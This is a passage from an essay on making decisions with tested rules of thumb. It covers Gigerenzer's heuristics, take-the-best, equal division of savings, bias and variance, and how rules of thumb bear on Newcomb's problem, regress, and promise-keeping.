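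A stronger objection is that the argument seems to apply to every decision. There could also be something about eating a sandwich that nobody has thought of. But people know roughly how sandwiches affect the body and have eaten a great many of them, so every sensible way of filling in the details favours eating one, at least if only the eater's own interests matter. The difficulty is greatest where the consequences spread widely and nobody has a record of similar choices to learn from. How many decisions are like that is an empirical question, and saying that the difficulty affects "any pair of actions" is a very strong answer.

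If the argument succeeds even for some large decisions, expected utility theory doesn't cover them. A donor who accepts the argument still has to give the money to A, give it to B or keep it, and she can't rank keeping it against the other two. She would have to choose on some other basis, such as a promise or a simple rule that has worked well for her before.

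## Deciding by tested rules of thumb

A donor who can't rank her options can still follow a rule that has worked for her before, and someone could try to make most of their decisions that way. If no fixed theory covers every problem, they could keep a set of simple rules, note where each one works, and revise the set as results come in. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues call such a set an adaptive toolbox. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe a rule as "ecologically rational" to the degree that it fits the environment in which someone uses it, so on this view no rule is good or bad in general.

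Doctors can use such a rule to sort patients who have just had a heart attack by risk. If the patient's systolic blood pressure has dropped below about 91, the risk is high. Otherwise, a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only if they also have sinus tachycardia, a type of fast heartbeat. The doctor asks at most three yes-or-no questions and ignores most of the hospital's measurements. Todd and Gigerenzer report that this rule classifies patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods.

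### A plumber and a predictor

As a procedure, deciding by tested rules has four steps.

1. Work out what type of situation you are in, and pick the rule that has worked best in that type.
2. If a mistake could be irreversible, choose an option whose worst result you could recover from instead.
3. Record what happened.
4. If the results are poor, change the rule or use it in fewer types of situation.

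Suppose a woman has a leaking tap. Her rule is to call whichever plumber a neighbour recommends, which has led to a lasting repair in 8 out of 10 jobs. Plumbers she found through online reviews made lasting repairs in 7 out of 10. A bad repair would mean a wet floor and a second bill, so she doesn't need to be especially cautious. She calls the neighbour's plumber, and a week later the tap leaks again. Her rule's record is now 8 out of 11, or 73 per cent, which is still better than the reviews. After another failure it would be 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent, and she would switch to reviews. When she smells gas near her boiler, she calls the gas emergency line instead of using either rule, because a mistake could kill her.

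Her first meeting with Newcomb's predictor is harder because she has no record for it, and two of her rules might apply. If she follows her rule of taking free money when nothing else depends on it, she takes both boxes. If she follows her rule of being trustworthy with people who can read her well, since they tend to treat her better, she takes only the opaque box. She has heard that earlier players who took one box left rich. Leaving the transparent box costs her $1,000, while being someone who takes it might cost her $1,000,000, so she takes only the opaque box and probably gets the million.

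That result doesn't settle whether she used the right rule, since the second box would have added $1,000. A two-boxer would say that she misclassified the situation, because the predictor had already filled the boxes. On this view, nothing else depended on whether she took the free money, so she had no reason to be cautious. The procedure gave her an answer without a decision theory, but only because she had already sided with one-boxers when she classified the situation.

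### Take the best

The best-known evidence for simple rules concerns a heuristic called take the best, which people can use to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure. Suppose you want to know which of two cities is larger, and you have several yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a top football team. Each cue has a validity:

validity = correct inferences using the cue / possible inferences using the cue

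Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of cities, exactly one city has a top football team. If that city is the larger one in 87 of the pairs, the football cue has a validity of 0.87. You look at the most valid cue first. If it favours one city, you choose that city and stop. If not, you go on to the next cue.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, review a test of this rule on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using cues such as writing scores. Each method learned from half of the data and then made predictions about the other half. Among the rivals was multiple regression, the standard statistical method, which gives the cues whatever weights best fit the known cases. Another was tallying, which counts how many cues favour each side. A rule called minimalist works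 like take the best but tries the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was best at fitting the data used to estimate it, but take-the-best was better at predicting new cases. Although the lead was only three percentage points, experienced decision theorists whom Gigerenzer's group asked to guess the result expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

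Nick Chater and colleagues then compared take the best with a neural network and other complex methods on the city problem. Take the best matched or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more. Henry Brighton pointed out that this test included cities the methods had already seen, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested only on new cities, take the best beat the other methods at every sample size.

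These results are about judgements with a correct answer that can be looked up, and they don't show that the same rules work for choosing between things people value in several ways. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) notes that no single large difference can sway a tally. This helps if one cue is misleading, but a person who chose a parachute by tallying might pick the cheaper, lighter and more comfortable one despite a hole in it.

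### Dividing savings equally

Investing is a less favourable setting for simple rules, since experts have spent decades on the mathematics. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to find the mix of assets with the best expected return for a given amount of risk. The simplest alternative is to divide the money equally among all available assets.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal division with 14 portfolio models on seven data sets. None of the models was consistently better than equal division in return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio's uncertain return, or the amount of trading.

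The models need estimates of how each asset will perform, and these can be wrong. With 25 assets, Markowitz's method requires 25 expected returns and 325 figures for how much the assets vary and move together, while equal division requires none. An earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), shows how much a small error can matter. Suppose two assets each have an expected return of 8 per cent, equal risk and a correlation of 0.99. The best mix is half of each. If someone mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, the method puts 635 per cent of their money into it by betting 535 per cent against the other.

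More data would reduce such errors, but investors typically use only 60 or 120 months of it. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, for figures typical of the US stock market, Markowitz's basic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50.

DeMiguel and colleagues used equal division as a benchmark and didn't recommend it. They found that the models should beat it when the record is long, there are few assets, and the true best mix is much better than an equal one. Many of the assets they tested were whole industries or national stock markets, so money divided equally between them was already well diversified. Equal division between a few individual shares would be riskier.

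Other researchers later proposed rules that seemed to beat equal division. Bowei Li tested 13 of them on 6,000 sampled data sets and found that none did so consistently. The rules were significantly better in at most 10 per cent of the data sets, and most did worse overall, so the earlier successes may have depended on which data sets researchers happened to use. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) defends the compromise of considering how much each asset varies but ignoring how the assets move together.

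### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians explain these results by dividing a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

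Suppose a baker wants to predict how many loaves she will sell tomorrow. The true average is 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so the noise is 20² = 400. The previous owner always expected to sell 104. That rule has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its total error is 4² + 400 = 416. The baker could instead predict the average of her own sales so far, which has no bias but has a variance of 400/n after n days. After 10 days her total error is 40 + 400 = 440, so the old rule is better even though it is biased. The two tie after 25 days, and after 100 days her own average is better, with an error of 404.

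A more flexible method usually has less bias and more variance. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, fitted curves to New York's daily temperatures in 2004. A curve with 26 adjustable numbers was off by 2.4°C on average, and one with five was off by 2.8°C. But the simpler curve predicted 2005 better, because the complicated one had fitted chance variations in the 2004 weather, which is called overfitting.

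Take the best keeps its variance low by ignoring how the cues overlap, and equal division has no variance because it estimates nothing. Whether this helps depends on the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments and compared take the best with a version that accounts for overlap. Take the best did better in one and worse in the other, and almost all of the difference came from variance.

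The same reasoning applies to revising the rules. The woman with the leaking tap would change her rule after two bad jobs, but a difference between 8 out of 12 and 7 out of 10 could easily be luck. If she reacts to every result, her choice of rule will have high variance too. She would do better to wait for a larger difference or a longer record.

### When more information wins

The advantage of simple rules depends on what they are compared with. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed data on house prices. The take-the-best rule beat ordinary regression when both were trained on 20 comparisons, but regression won when they were trained on 100.

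They also showed that both heuristics are extreme versions of ordinary statistical learning, in which a learner starts with some belief about the cues and corrects it using data. If she is certain in advance that every cue deserves equal weight, no data can change her mind, and she is tallying. If she is certain that she can ignore overlap between the cues, she is using take the best. If she has no starting belief, she is doing something close to regression. Between these extremes are learners who start with a heuristic's assumption but hold it less firmly.

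Parpart and colleagues tested the whole range of learners on the 20 data sets that had made take-the-best famous. On every data set, a learner somewhere in the middle of the range did best. They conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, and that the heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions are roughly right. When they supplied the direction of each cue in advance, regression even beat tallying, because it could no longer get the directions wrong.

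This is a serious objection to the idea that simplicity itself improves decisions, but it weakens the practical case for rules of thumb less, because someone still has to decide how firmly to hold the starting belief before seeing the new cases, and few people could do the calculation in their heads. When a computer is available, combining the two approaches makes sense. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) does this by using tallying or take the best as the starting point for a regression and letting the data adjust it.

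### Decision theories as heuristics

Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Decision theories as heuristics* that much of the debate over Newcomb's problem is really about rules of thumb for agents with limited time and knowledge. In the usual story, a CDT agent takes both boxes because her choice can't affect what is in them. But if she doesn't know how the predictor works, she might leave some chance that it can, for instance through a trapdoor. Let c be that chance. If there is such a link, taking one box earns her $999,000 more, and if not, it costs her $1,000. She should take one box when:

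c × 999,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000

That is true when c is above one in a thousand. Similarly, an EDT agent might conceivably take both boxes if it considered all the evidence that their contents are already fixed, as well as the predictor's record. People still discuss the problem without settling these details. Cotton-Barratt infers that they are comparing what each theory recommends when someone applies it quickly to the most obvious features of the case.

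If so, it makes sense to ask where each theory works. Cotton-Barratt hypothesises that CDT is the best procedure when there are no other agents, or only ones simple enough to model, and that UDT is best when there are agents too complex to model. A commenter objected that UDT also matters for someone who is alone, such as an absent-minded driver who needs to take the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. The correction is fair, and step 4 of the procedure calls for it because it changes when someone would use the rule.

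Several commenters agreed with Soares and Fallenstein that the ideal has to come first, because nobody can tell how good an approximation is without knowing what it approximates. Cotton-Barratt replied that we can often see that one heuristic does better than another without knowing the ideal. The tests of take-the-best support this reply, since researchers could rank the rules by counting correct answers. In Newcomb's problem, though, the two sides disagree about what to count.

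### What formal theory is still for

In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2025) defends formal decision theory against people who reject it as unrealistic. Her best argument is that anyone who judges a decision good or bad has already assumed some decision problem, whether or not they write it down. The woman who prefers her neighbour's plumber has assumed that only lasting repairs matter. If she also cared about price, the reviews might have the better record. When people can't agree on what matters, Hullman suggests trying several utility functions and seeing how much the answer changes.

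She also answers the complaint that real people don't reason like ideal agents. The theory can still set an upper limit on how well anyone could do with the information available. If the limit in some task were 72 per cent, for example, a rule that got 71 per cent right would hardly be worth improving.

A commenter who had helped schedule salmon fishing in British Columbia remembered being told that his model was worthless because nobody could measure the fish populations. He agreed the estimates were poor, but thought managing without a model meant even more guessing. Another commenter answered that a model built on very noisy data is not much better than a vague guess and easily makes people overconfident. The portfolio results support the second commenter about the numbers a model produces, but they don't count against writing the assumptions down.

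In *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018) propose that decision theory can be used to question someone's intuition, even if it doesn't supply the answer. This role fits well with rules of thumb. For instance, Todd and Gigerenzer accept that the minimalist rule can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. They don't think this matters when the rule makes fairly accurate predictions, and for guessing the sizes of cities they are probably right. But if someone used the rule to decide which goods to swap, a trader could move her from C to B to A and back to C, charging a small fee for each swap. Decision theory gives her a reason to avoid using the rule for such swaps before she has lost any money.

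### The regress of rules

Someone who chooses rules by type of situation needs a way to tell the types apart. If that takes another rule, she seems to need a further rule for choosing that one, and so on without end.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer list conditions that favour each heuristic. Take the best does relatively well when some cues are much more valid than others, the cues overlap and information is scarce. Equal division does well when there are many options, little data and a lot of unpredictability. But people turn to these rules because they lack data, and they need data to find out how valid the cues are. The conditions aren't fully settled either. Goldstein and Gigerenzer list little overlap between cues as a condition that favours tallying, which weights cues equally, but in the same paper they cite an older finding that equal weights do well when cues are correlated.

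The regress is just as much a problem for formal theories. An agent who wants to stop thinking at the best moment has to calculate the value of further thought, and Todd and Gigerenzer point out that this can take more knowledge than the original decision. There may not even be a best plan, because almost any plan can be improved by adding a useful errand. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock imagines an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to the first is slightly better than delivering it to the second. But delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better still, and delivering it to the first and then recharging is even better.

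Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, stops the regress by giving up the demand that the highest level be optimal. He treats each calculation as an argument that a fuller one can defeat. In his example, someone is wondering whether to rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car worth 2 units of utility. There is a 40 per cent chance that his department will pay. Counting only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, the Alfa is worth 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't:

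0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4

So he has an argument for the Alfa. Then he thinks of how annoyed his chairman will be, which lowers the values to 8 and −4:

0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8

Now he should rent the economy car. He could go on to consider his colleagues or the weather, but, as Loui puts it, "at some level, one has to take one's chances" and act on the best argument so far.

Rules can also be chosen partly by feedback. *Simple trees in complex forests* (2016) describes a program that starts with separate building blocks for searching, stopping and deciding, and learns from its results how to combine them into the take-the-best rule. Hedge, the algorithm that weights options by their past losses, could similarly use feedback to choose between whole rules, and it is guaranteed not to do much worse in the long run than the best rule on its list.

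These replies show that a person can stop the regress by leaving something fixed at the top, even if it is only a habit of reconsidering after bad results. But the organiser in Skalse's counterexample could study that habit along with the rest of the toolbox and fill her boxes accordingly. *Cognitive success* argues that no way of learning from experience is universally reliable, or even universally optimal, and takes this as a reason to use methods suited to local conditions. This supports using a toolbox rather than a single rule, but it doesn't show that the toolbox can't be broken.

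### What counts as having worked

Clifton and DiGiovanni raise a deeper problem. Keeping the rules that have worked requires a standard of success, and they doubt that any version of "good performance" gives much guidance. Avoiding guaranteed losses rules out very little, and long-run guarantees require endless repetition. People sometimes also reject a rule because its advice seems wrong, such as when it implies that they have no idea how to do good. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that if consequences are what matter, disliking a conclusion is not evidence against the rule that produced it.

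The remaining support for a rule of thumb is its track record. But a past success matters only if whatever caused it is still at work, and we need a reason to believe that it is. If the reason is that such beliefs have usually been right, we need a reason to trust that record too. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we eventually have to rely on principles we accept for reasons other than their track record, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. One commenter replied that people accept those principles only because they have worked. But "Occam's razor worked until today and will now stop" fits the past as well as "Occam's razor will keep working" does, and people usually dismiss the first hypothesis because it is more complicated, which already assumes Occam's razor.

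They are right that a record can't justify itself. But for many decisions, the person choosing can set the standard, because she knows what she wants and can see whether she got it. Todd and Gigerenzer judge rules by accuracy, speed and how little information they need, and a doctor or a householder can check all three. Anyone who relies on a rule's record has to assume that the future will resemble the past, but so does anyone who estimates a probability from past cases.

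This reply doesn't help with goals whose results nobody sees. A donor who wants to improve the distant future will never learn which of her gifts did so. She can only record substitutes, such as whether a charity met its targets, and she needs some other reason to think these are connected to her goal.

### New kinds of case

Even a long and clear record may be a poor guide to a new kind of problem. Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe a rule for forecasting tennis matches, which is to pick the player more people have heard of. At Wimbledon in 2003, researchers asked amateur players which names they recognised. The rule got 72 per cent of the men's matches right, against 69 per cent for the official seeding, a difference of about four matches out of 127. In 2005, when researchers combined the answers of amateurs and other people, the rule got 70 per cent right, the same as the seeding. But in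 the first round of the 2004 European football championship, the rule did worse than the average expert.

Asking why a rule works is a better guide to where it will work than its score. Newspapers write more about players who win, and people recognise names they have read. The rule should therefore work for other contests where press coverage follows success, and fail where people know a name for some other reason. The amateurs at Wimbledon, for instance, were German and recognised more of the German players, who did badly. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept that a rough account of this kind can be enough.

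Todd and Gigerenzer argue that simple rules also cope better with change, because the most important cues are the most likely to stay important. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) cites Google's model for tracking flu, which used 45 variables selected from 50 million search queries. Predicting that the latest figure will repeat can outperform it. This rule can't anticipate a change, but it adjusts as soon as the next figure arrives. The tests of take the best give less support to the claim that simple rules cope better with change, because the "new" cases were other schools or cities from the same data sets rather than new kinds of problem.

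For an unfamiliar problem, the procedure therefore has to rely on caution, which can prevent only the dangers that someone has thought of. The cook who broke a doubtful egg into a saucer was guarding against rotten eggs but not salmonella. Formal theories have the same weakness, since their tables also leave out what nobody foresaw. A cautious person can still limit the damage from a surprise, without knowing what it will be, by keeping money in reserve, trying things on a small scale first and avoiding choices she can't undo.

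### Keeping promises

A person may be unable to make a firm commitment if she revises her rules whenever the results suggest she should. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem would leave her in the desert if he expected her to reconsider her rule about promises once she was safe.

She can answer this by limiting when she revises. She could keep every promise she has made, and think about whether to make such promises only when she is not bound by one. Gilboa and colleagues mention the oldest example of binding oneself, Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Todd and Gigerenzer suggest that emotions can have a similar effect, as when falling in love stops people from looking for a better partner.

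Simple rules can make cooperation easier. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, two players who reason backwards from the end both defect throughout. Defecting is better in the last round, so cooperating in the round before can't secure cooperation later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that two players do better with tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. With the payoffs from Topper's simulations, two such players earn 70 points each over ten rounds, while two defectors earn 40 each. But either tit-for-tat player could earn 73 by defecting in the last round, so both have to keep following the rule even when breaking it would earn more points.

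Pollock gives a reason to think that keeping to a plan can be rational. In his example, someone has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a truck built to carry one ton. The best single trip is to take both and risk breaking the springs, but if there is time, two trips are better. Taking the gold alone makes sense only as part of the two-trip plan, so she should choose between plans rather than separate trips. This doesn't completely cover the hitchhiker case, because by the time the hitchhiker has to pay, the rest of her plan has already succeeded.

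Firm rules can also be exploited. Someone who never reconsiders a promise will keep paying a cheat, as the UDT agent did with the people pretending to be Omega. She could make an exception for promises obtained by deceiving her. That shouldn't worry an honest driver, as long as he is confident she won't look for other exceptions on the way to the bank.
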